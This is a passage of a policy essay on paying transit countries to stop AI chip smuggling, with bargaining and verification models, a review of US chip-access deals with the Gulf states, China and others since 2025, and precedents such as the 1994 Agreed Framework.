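Let V be the most a payer would give a state each year to stop chip smuggling, G what the state gains each year from the smuggling, and C what it would spend each year on enforcement. The state needs at least G + C to be no worse off, so no deal is possible if V is less than G + C.

Where the payment falls between those limits depends on bargaining:

P = G + C + b(V − G − C)

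The expression in brackets is the total gain from a deal. The state's bargaining share, b, is the fraction of that gain it receives, from 0 to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is $1,000 million, G is $60 million, C is $40 million and b is 0.25. The payment has to be between $100 million and $1,000 million, so the gain to divide is $900 million. The state gets a quarter of that, $225 million, plus its $100 million in costs, for a total payment of $325 million a year.

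The payer could provide compute of the same value. Renting one chip for a year (8,760 hours) costs $17,520 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so the $325 million would pay for about 18,550 chips for a year.

The bargaining share depends on how badly each side needs the deal. A state that controls one of very few routes might win half the gain, which would raise the payment to $550 million. A state that needs American chips for its own data centres would probably win less. The payment also rises with the cost of restraint. If Chinese retaliation would cost the state $200 million a year, its minimum rises to $300 million and the payment to $475 million.

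V is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the state's traffic were 40,000 chips a year, a V of $1 billion would mean that keeping each chip out of China was worth $25,000 to the payer. US policy makes that figure hard to defend. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. It then approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026, according to congressional data that Head Topics reported.

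That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2025. Approved chips may not all have shipped, and smugglers' customers often want newer models than the H200. Still, each smuggled chip matters less when China can legally buy so many others. Legal sales may reduce smuggling, which would also lower G.

### When the money would move

Paying the whole amount at the start of the year leaves the payer with no leverage afterward, while paying nothing until the end means the state has to hire inspectors with its own money and trust the payer. One compromise is to pay the enforcement cost in advance and the rest later. In the example, the state would get $40 million at the start and then about $71 million after each quarter in which it met its targets.

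*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests two arrangements that would suit such a contract. The two sides could take small, reversible steps before making larger commitments. Alternatively, each could place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if they break the agreement.

However, quarterly checks would miss many violations. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it more than two years after the first suspicions. The contract would need to let the payer reduce later instalments when old violations were discovered.

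### Compute or cash

A payer can offer cash, time on machines that American companies operate, or the chips themselves. The table compares a $325 million payment in each form.

| | Cash | Rented compute | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it buys | Anything the state wants | About 18,550 chips for a year | About 10,400 chips to keep |
| Cost to the giver | The full amount | Close to the full amount while chips are scarce | The full amount, and perhaps a delay for other buyers |
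| What the receiver needs | A working budget system | Engineers, internet access and uses for AI | The same, plus a data centre and 15 to 20 megawatts of power |
| Main way it can go wrong | Corruption or waste | Time on the machines goes unused or to a barred customer | The chips are smuggled |
| How the giver withdraws it | Stops the next instalment | Switches it off | Cannot, once the chips arrive |

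The number of chips to keep is based on an assumed price of about $31,000 each, the average in the Super Micro allegations. The power estimate is based on an assumed 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling.

Compute isn't cheap to give away, even for a country full of data centres. According to AI Frontiers, American companies were already competing for scarce chips in late 2025, so someone else would have paid for any hour given to a foreign government. Paying in compute has the political advantage of keeping the money with American companies. Lu and Winter-Levy add that it has a commercial advantage, because a country that has built its systems on one supplier's cloud finds it expensive to switch.

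That is a disadvantage for the recipient, which may not be able to use all the compute. Lu and Winter-Levy say American firms hesitate to build data centres in poorer countries partly because skilled labour is scarce and demand is weak. If the state in the example could use only 40% of the compute it receives, it would need $250 million of compute to cover its $100 million in costs. If it could use only 10%, it would need $1 billion, which is the most the payer would give, and the deal would barely be worth making.

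Paying in chips is the strangest option because it sends more chips to a place where smuggling is a known problem. If a fifth of the 10,400 chips were smuggled to the payer's rival, the rival would gain about 2,080 chips. At $25,000 each, that would cancel $52 million of the benefit the payer had paid for.

Chinese companies can also use chips abroad without smuggling them, by renting them. AI Frontiers argues that countries without a clear plan for their chips may rent them out, and that the largest customers outside the United States would probably be Chinese AI developers. Having these countries rent compute from American data centres instead would avoid most of this problem, because the operator can check who its customers are and stop prohibited uses.

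The payer can also cut off rented compute at once. This helps it enforce the deal, but a dispute over customs could then interrupt service in the recipient's hospitals or universities. Cash is the better payment for a state with few engineers. Compute makes more sense for a state like Malaysia that already has a data-centre industry, if it comes as rented time with a notice period before withdrawal.

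### When the traffic moves elsewhere

Smugglers who lose one route have good reason to look for another. Epoch AI notes that banned chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On a $31,000 chip, the difference is at least $15,000, enough to pay for a longer route.

If 60% of the trade in the earlier example reroutes through other countries, the payer gets only 40% of the benefit. V then falls from $1,000 million to $400 million and the payment falls to $175 million, even though the state has done everything it promised. In general, if a fraction r of the trade reroutes, the payment in millions of dollars is 325 − 250r. At 90%, V is $100 million, which just covers the state's costs. If more than 90% reroutes, no deal is worth making.

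Paying to stop smuggling through a single port is unlikely to be enough. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Smuggling routes can therefore start in the paying country itself, where paying foreign governments doesn't help.

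The payer could sign up several states at once, but each state could then demand more money. If there are three transit states and any one that stays out attracts 60% of the trade, the third signature raises the scheme's value to the payer from $400 million to $1,000 million. Each state could claim that $600 million by threatening to stay out, and their claims would total $1,800 million, more than the whole scheme is worth. The payer would need to offer all three the same terms with a common deadline and be willing to walk away if one held out.

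### Rewards for having a problem

The formula pays a state more if more smuggling passes through it. If traffic in the example doubled before the negotiations, V would be $2,000 million and G would be $120 million. With enforcement costs unchanged, the payment would rise from $325 million to $620 million. A government that expected such a deal could therefore earn an extra $295 million a year by temporarily neglecting customs enforcement. Neighbours that had always enforced the rules would get nothing, and might question whether enforcement had been worthwhile.

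A contract can remove some of this incentive by measuring progress against smuggling levels from before the scheme was announced. That works only if the old figures are reliable, and national estimates are very rough. A payer could instead fund inspectors and equipment in every state that meets a standard, whatever its past smuggling levels. The Secure Chips Agreement is similar in that any compliant country would be able to buy chips.

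Paying governments for meeting a standard would send money to places that had little smuggling to stop, so the payer would get less restraint for each dollar. But it would avoid teaching governments that smuggling is a source of income. This design is better when the payer expects to deal with many countries over many years. For a single urgent leak, paying against a fixed baseline would be cheaper.

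### Who checks the results

The easiest evidence for a transit state to provide is its own record of inspections, seizures and prosecutions, but this is also the easiest evidence to inflate. A count of inspections doesn't distinguish between checks on honest companies and checks on suspicious ones. Seizures are ambiguous too, because they may rise when enforcement improves or when smuggling increases.

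Trade statistics are a partial check. Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade didn't match, which suggested a problem that wasn't visible in Malaysia's figures alone. A payer could also track the price of banned chips in China, which should rise if fewer get through. But smuggling through any country affects that price, so it can't show which government kept its promise. Counting the chips in data centres and comparing the totals with import records is more direct, as long as outside inspectors can visit without having to agree a date with the operator.

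The state's temptation to cheat has a simple formula. A state that takes the payment and lets the trade continue keeps G and saves C. If its chance of being caught is q, and it then loses that year's payment, honesty is the better choice only when:

q × P ≥ G + C

If a government is paid $325 million and could gain $100 million by cheating, the payer has to catch cheating at least 31% of the time to deter it. With a payment of $175 million, the threshold rises to 57%. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of diverted compute is detected. That is a slightly different measure from the chance of catching a government, and a state that would also lose future payments has more reason to comply. Even so, a one-year contract would be a bad deal for the payer at today's detection rate.

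*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on being able to confirm who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either. A payment scheme would have to pay for these checks as well as for the restraint.

### Penalties instead of payments

The United States has so far put more effort into threats than payments. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American chip exports, created the licence requirement for the five countries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and might respond with import restrictions, tougher chip licensing or a lower status in the American export-control system.

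Officials will judge licence applications case by case, considering how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it coordinates with the American agency on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Good enforcement therefore earns a country easier access to chips, which makes the system a kind of restraint payment, although nobody has set the amount.

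The rule also covers Chinese use of foreign data centres. A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. The law firm analysis *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

A threat lowers the payment by making the state worse off without a deal. Suppose that without a deal the United States would impose penalties costing the state $150 million a year, at no cost to Washington. In the bargaining formula, the payment falls by (1 − b) times the penalty, or $112.5 million, to $212.5 million. At a penalty of about $433 million, the state would enforce the rules without payment.

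This is cheaper for the payer, but penalties reduce American companies' sales and fall on honest local firms as well as smugglers. The licence requirement for the five countries exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided that exporters report the sales, so a Malaysian cloud company faces a requirement that an American competitor in Malaysia avoids.

Threats may also push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud providers in South-East Asia typically charge 20–40% less than American ones. When they wrote in July 2025, China couldn't make enough advanced chips for its own needs, which limited what it could offer. But cheap services that need fewer top-end chips are a realistic alternative, and as that alternative becomes more attractive, countries lose less by refusing American terms.

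Penalties require investigators as well. CNAS (2025) found that the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even after its workload grew sharply in 2022. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the grey market is growing faster than the bureaucracy meant to contain it. A government that can't tell which countries are cheating will struggle to punish or pay the right ones, so more money for investigators would improve either policy.

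### Location checks on chips

Another approach is to verify the chip's location. One method sends the chip a coded message from a trusted server and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China.

Nvidia had built location-checking technology by December 2025, and a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to material listed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The bill would require location checks on exported advanced chips. As an incentive for manufacturers, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lighter export restrictions for chips with security features and tighter ones for chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse.

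Buyers may not welcome hardware that reports to a foreign government. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that built-in enforcement could lead governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to turn to suppliers in places such as France or Israel. Those suppliers would first have to make chips that compete with Nvidia's, so this danger is less immediate than smuggling. Location checks would also do little about chips already sold without the feature.

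Even when a chip reveals its position, the local police in a transit state still have to act on the information. Location checks are therefore more useful alongside payments than instead of them, because they make cheating easier to detect. In the invented example, when the chance of catching the state is 25%, a one-year payment has to reach $400 million to keep it honest, which is the most the payer would give once 60% of the trade has rerouted. If location checks raised the chance of catching it to 60%, about $167 million would be enough.

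## Chip-access deals made since 2025

Since 2025 the United States has traded access to AI chips for foreign investment, security promises and cash for the Treasury. Most of these deals require buyers to accept terms against smuggling, and the US government doesn't pay them for doing so. Buyers still pay the market price for the chips. The government gives them permission to buy, which has value only because export controls would otherwise block or delay the sale.

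### A quota for most of the world

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI diffusion rule. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. Nearly every other country fell into a middle group that could buy only limited quantities.

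A company in a middle-group country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Each country in the group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, and a government that signed an agreement with the United States could double that. Large American cloud companies could earn a trusted status that let them build more, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25% in the group.

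The country cap of 50,000 chips over three years did not vary with population. A country of 5 million people could have imported 10,000 chips per million people, while India, with about 1.4 billion people, could have imported about 36 per million. Few governments of very poor countries would have come near the cap, because 50,000 chips at $31,000 each cost $1.55 billion. That is over 3% of the annual income of a country of 50 million people who earn $900 each.

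Even so, the framework was closer to a general offer than anything since. A government could look up its quota and knew that an agreement would double it. But the framework set out no path into the top group. Carnegie recommended adding one, partly so that the policy would not look like a permanent exclusion of the Global South. Some well-off partners were also unhappy, because Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all in the middle group.

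Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never applied to any sales. The rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

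### The United Arab Emirates

The Gulf deals grew out of a private contract. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company that had agreed to avoid Chinese technology. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the binding agreement behind the investment. G42 had to check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese customers. A joint committee would review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, although the agreement did not require either. In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres.

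That contract has much of what a restraint payment needs, including regular checks, a penalty, and a court that neither side controls. The larger deal that followed is vaguer. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a partnership under which the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. G42 would receive 100,000 of them, and the other 400,000 would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, for data centres in the UAE.

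The UAE made security promises and, the White House said at the time, agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones it would host. Chavez expected the licences to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel and to give American officials the right to inspect the sites. In October 2025 the two governments were still negotiating the details, and the United States had not authorised the exports. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 of the newest Blackwell chips.

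The US made its biggest concession in July 2026, with a rule that lets Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The Emirati companies are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and the American ones include Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned corporations not on the list, still need a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), criticised press accounts that called the controlled goods licence-free, because the rule mostly widens exceptions to licensing and leaves the requirements in place.

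G42 and Core42 must also become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define what this involves. If it means moving their headquarters or ownership to the United States, some of their profits and the tax on those profits could move there too.

It is hard to say what the UAE gave in return for these chips. The rule's stated reasons include Emirati investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion, the UAE's help during the American strikes on Iran, and its improving export controls. Nobody has published how many chips each of these was worth, so the bargaining formula for restraint payments can't be checked against the deal. The deal was very generous by the standards of the diffusion rule. G42's planned share alone would come to 300,000 chips over three years, six times the old national cap, and each Blackwell chip is several times as powerful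 as the H100 in which the cap was measured.

American companies would still own most of the computing power, and American cloud companies would earn the margin on four chips in every five. The UAE would gain from the land, electricity and construction, and its residents would have large data centres nearby.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's deals began on the same trip, when its government pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States across many industries. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, agreed with Amazon's cloud division to jointly invest over $5 billion in data centres that Amazon would operate. Humain also made a deal with Nvidia for 18,000 Blackwell chips that it would run itself, with plans for hundreds of thousands more over five years.

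Humain would have more control over its Nvidia chips than G42 has over the machines Microsoft runs in its buildings. But in October 2025 Chavez could find no announced security agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42 for either Saudi deal, and no American export licence for the first shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 chips for Humain, in the same decision that authorised chips for G42.

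Announcements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE tend to measure projects in electrical power, which makes them sound larger than their chip orders. Humain's first 18,000 chips are for a planned 500-megawatt site. At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 36 megawatts, or 7% of the site's capacity. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, a campus that G42 is building for OpenAI and others, would start with about 100,000 chips, which need about a fifth of that power. A buyer can announce the remaining capacity years before anyone licenses the chips to fill it.

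### Selling to China for a share of the price

While the Gulf states offered investment, Nvidia and its rival AMD offered the US government a share of their revenue from chip sales to China. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with earlier controls. Three months later, the administration told Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By August, the two companies had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

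The arrangement had little time to raise money. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing it. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, state media had called the chip unsafe, and state-funded data centres could not use foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

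A charge on sales to China may also conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. The next version was an import tariff. When Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China. They went through independent testing there, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they entered. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

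The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule behind these sales, introduced case-by-case review of licence applications that the government had previously presumed it would refuse. Exporters could send China and Macau no more than half as many chips of each type as they sold to customers in the United States. They had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American buyers, and Chinese customers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

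China then put its own limits on the trade. A state planning agency approved each purchase individually, and most of the chips a Chinese company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a senior American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each that summer. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to 25 October, and announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

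Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figures. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia recorded many of the sales in another quarter or the count is too high.

Both versions of the arrangement send money to the frontier AI state, which is the opposite of most benefit-sharing. If Nvidia wants to keep $10,000 from each chip after giving the government 15% of the price, it has to charge $11,765, and the Chinese buyer bears the cost. If competition holds the price at $10,000, Nvidia keeps $8,500 and its shareholders bear the cost. The US Treasury collects at least $1,500 per chip either way.

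A 25% tariff on the full $2.4 billion would raise $600 million in one quarter, though the true figure may be lower because customs value can differ from the sale price. The $600 million would be 75 times what the Export-Import Bank authorised over almost four years to help other countries buy American AI technology.

The revenue also changes the purpose of the controls, because a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve more of them, whatever its security officials advise. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 15% deal, saying "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Other countries that Washington asks to stop chips reaching China can also see that Washington will allow the sales for a fee.

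### The American AI Exports Program

Most countries will never negotiate with an American president. They can instead buy through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. The government asks groups of companies to assemble complete packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications, then helps them find foreign buyers. Officials now call the program the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence".

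The Commerce Department was due to invite proposals for the programme by October 2025, but the first window ran from April to June 2026. It drew 78 applications, about three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. In November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. Selection brings government support but not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The groups also get priority when officials review their export licences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. So by late 2026 the programme had produced a list of sellers. A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, opened on 30 November.

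The programme has some public money behind it, but not much compared with what companies spend. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the two likely lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation, can commit about $305 billion over six years. That is roughly $50 billion a year for projects of every kind, including railways and mines, while America's biggest cloud companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026. The public support is also mostly loans and guarantees, so the buyer has to repay what it borrows.

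IFP wants the money to go to countries where American companies are weak, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and not to the Gulf or the European Union, where they are well established. It also suggests smaller packages, because many developing countries have no use for a whole data centre. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme shouldn't just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it does, other countries will gain little beyond what the market would have brought them, and the programme will hardly count as benefit-sharing.

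Staffing also limits the programme. The Commerce Department's foreign commercial service, which runs it overseas, has about 200 people and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Its officials say those posts cover about 95% of the world's GDP. The countries left out are mostly small or poor economies, which companies have the least reason to enter without government help.

In August 2026 the US State Department also launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The G7 countries had discussed access for "trusted partners" in June. All seven are rich, and any list of partners they drew up would probably resemble the diffusion rule's top group, which contained no low- or middle-income country.

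### Malaysia, India and Kenya

Malaysia received one of the five new licence requirements in November 2026, although its many data centres and its smuggling problem should give it something to bargain with. About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

Days before the US rule on remote access to AI chips came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector would need these records to find missing chips. Malaysia is therefore starting to do some of what a restraint deal would require, with at most a hope of easier licences in return.

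The United States does not enforce its chip licence requirement for India or Kenya. When the diffusion rule lapsed, India lost its quota and the limit that came with it, so its companies can buy as many chips as they can afford. Carnegie had suggested that Washington ask India to lower trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and act against chip smuggling. With no licence to withhold, the United States has much less to offer in return.

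Microsoft and G42 planned a 1-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, but the project has reportedly stalled. Kenya's peak electricity demand is only a little over 2 gigawatts, so the data centre would have needed a huge expansion of the grid. IFP treats the project as a lesson in matching projects to real demand. The case also shows why relaxing export controls does so little for poor countries, which mostly lack money, power and customers rather than permission to buy chips.

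### What China offers

China's most widely available offer is free AI models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it, and other Chinese companies have released powerful models too. These models reach more countries than any American chip deal because governments don't need a treaty or an export licence to use them, though users still need computers to run them.

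In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai, and said that China would share its experience and products with other countries, especially in the Global South. The announcement included no figures for the chips or money members would receive. The proposal offers poorer governments a say in decisions, which the American programmes do not.

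Hardware is China's weak point, and while its chip shortage lasts, it can't match the volumes planned for the Gulf. DeepSeek's founder asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model and was allocated 16,000, according to a leaked transcript that Tom's Hardware describes and DeepSeek has not confirmed. Huawei's 2026 output will be about 750,000 chips for all of China's AI companies, according to the same report.

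Chinese companies can still compete for smaller customers. IFP warns that they may bundle a modest number of chips with other technology infrastructure, which would suit a country that wants a working service more than a giant data centre. Chinese cloud companies also charge lower prices in South-East Asia, which would help.

### Recipients by income

The table uses the World Bank's July 2025 income groups. It includes countries that were offered chips and some that received new restrictions instead.

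| Income group | Country | What was on offer | What the country gives | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 chips a year, four-fifths for American companies | Investment, exclusion of Chinese technology, inspections | Approved buyers need no licence |
| High | Saudi Arabia | 18,000 chips at first, perhaps hundreds of thousands later | Investment, similar security terms | Up to 35,000 chips authorised |
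| High | Singapore | No deal | Nothing | New licence requirement |
| Upper-middle | China | H200s, up to half the number sold in the United States | 25% tariff | Sales halted after a $2.4 billion quarter |
| Upper-middle | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | No deal | Malaysia will make data centres disclose chip imports | New licence requirement |
| Lower-middle | India | 50,000 chips over three years, or double with an agreement | An agreement with the United States, for the higher figure | Quota withdrawn, no licence needed |
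| Lower-middle | Kenya | A 1-gigawatt data centre | A site for it | Reportedly stalled |
| Low | None | | | |

The two Gulf states with the best terms are both rich and have fewer than 50 million people between them. Wealth alone wasn't enough, since Singapore is richer per person than Saudi Arabia but faced a restriction. The Gulf states could also offer cheap energy, huge investment and help against Iran. No low-income country appears in any of these deals, and American policy is only part of the reason.

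### Control, promotion or leverage

Carnegie's article identifies three aims of American policy that often conflict: keeping the chips at home (control), selling them as widely as possible (promotion, or diffusion), and trading them for concessions (leverage).

Keeping AI chips in the United States appeals to many national security officials and some Republicans in Congress, because chips there can't be smuggled out of warehouses in places such as Johor, Malaysia, or seized by foreign governments. A commission that advises Congress on China has called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI, which would involve gathering large numbers of chips. Carnegie objects that American companies can't get enough electricity at home quickly, so they need sites in countries such as Canada and Norway. Japan and the Netherlands, which make chip-making equipment, might also stop helping to keep it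 from China if Washington restricted chip sales to them.

Chip and cloud companies favour promoting exports. Oracle urged the government to "flood the zone", and Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. This approach worked poorly for the H200 in China, where Washington allowed sales but Beijing mostly blocked them because it wants a domestic chip industry. The argument is stronger in countries without such an industry, where an early American sale may keep a customer for years. But selling widely also makes smuggling easier and gives up the leverage that comes from threatening to refuse sales.

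Winter-Levy and Tawil want the US government to use exports as leverage over other countries. The UAE deal is the best evidence that this works. G42 cut its ties to Chinese technology, and the UAE promised large investments. But the UAE had an unusual amount to offer and wanted chips unusually badly, and the deal took the United States about a year of high-level diplomacy.

Carnegie recommended a simpler set of country tiers that would still allow agreements with important swing states. This is also the best of these options for countries with little to trade, because a published tier gives every government in it the same terms without a negotiation. However, a rule is harder for Washington to use in bargaining. After withdrawing the diffusion rule, the Trump administration chose individual deals and targeted restrictions, which favour governments that can get a president's attention.

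## Whether promised payments last: earlier deals that paid for restraint

Many deals over AI require one side to act before the other. A transit state closes a smuggling route now and collects its money over several years, or a country provides land and electricity for data centres in return for access to models that nobody has built yet. By the time payment is due, the side that owes it may no longer need what it received. Economists call this a **commitment problem**. Both sides would gain from a binding promise, but one of them will later have good reason to break it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* treats the ability to make credible promises as a key factor in bargaining, from trade to international conflict.

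### A deal in two years

Suppose closing a smuggling route costs a transit state $30 million in the first year and, for simplicity, keeping it closed in the second year costs nothing. The closure is worth $100 million to the payer, which promises the state $60 million in the second year. If it pays, the state ends up $30 million better off and the payer $40 million better off.

In the second year, the payer's decision depends on how much the state could still harm it. If reopening the route would cost the payer another $100 million, paying $60 million is cheaper. But by then the payer's rival may have learned to make its own chips, in which case reopening the route would do the payer little or no harm.

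| Harm the state could still do in year two | What the payer hands over | State's result | Payer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $60 million | +$30 million | +$40 million |
| $20 million | At most $20 million | −$10 million at best | +$80 million at least |
| None | Nothing | −$30 million | +$100 million |

A government that expects the outcome in the last row will refuse the deal, and the two sides will lose a joint gain of $70 million. If the government thinks its leverage will survive intact with probability p and otherwise vanish, it should accept only when p × payment is at least $30 million. If the promised payment is $60 million, p must be at least 50%. The payer will not pay more than the $100 million of harm it would avoid, so if p is below 30%, no promise is large enough.

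The leverage a country gains from being able to stop chip smuggling can shrink very fast, as it did when Washington approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. A country that had closed its port to smugglers that autumn in return for money promised for 2027 would then have had a weak claim to that money.

A payer that deals with many governments has some reason to keep its word, because the next government will look at how it treated the last. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that reputation won't hold a great power to a deal if breaking it would secure a lead that nobody else could challenge. A payer would gain much less by withholding payment from a transit state, so reputation should count for more in that case.

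### Fuel oil for a nuclear freeze

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is the closest precedent for paying a hostile or indifferent government to stop doing something. North Korea shut down its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon under international inspection. In return, it was to get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, according to Niksch (2003), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. An international body called KEDO delivered the oil and managed the reactor construction. The United States was to hand over the reactors only at the end, while North Korea kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for four to six weapons.

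The United States gave KEDO $405.1 million between 1995 and 2004 (Manyin, 2005, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*), while South Korea and Japan paid most of the cost of the reactors. The money was often late. The yearly cost of the oil rose from about $30 million to over $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and the administration had to ask Congress for funding every year. U.S. senators heard at a 1998 hearing that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its deliveries. North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work on its plutonium separation plant. The reactors, due in 2003, had been delayed until well beyond 2010.

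From 1998, Congress also made the money conditional on the president certifying progress in nuclear and missile talks, although missiles had not been part of the original deal. President Bush's administration, which took office in 2001, was much more sceptical of the deal. In October 2002 it disclosed that North Korea had been running a secret uranium-enrichment programme, a different way to make bomb material. KEDO stopped the oil shipments from December, and North Korea restarted its reactor in February 2003.

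The deal did well at limiting what it covered. The working reactor could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and two larger ones under construction could together have made enough for nearly 30. The eight-year freeze prevented at least eight bombs' worth and cost the United States about $50 million a year. Manyin reports critics' argument that the aid propped up the regime and encouraged it to extract more by threats. Critics also point out that the weapons effort moved from plutonium to uranium. A chip deal that ignored rented chips would leave a similar gap. An American payment for stopping smugglers would probably need a vote in Congress each year, as the oil did.

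### Border control for €6 billion

In March 2016 Turkey agreed with the European Union to take back migrants who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands and to stop new routes from opening. For each Syrian whom Turkey took back, the EU would resettle another from Turkey. The EU also promised €3 billion for refugees in Turkey, a further €3 billion by the end of 2018, faster progress on visa-free travel, and renewed work on Turkey's application to join.

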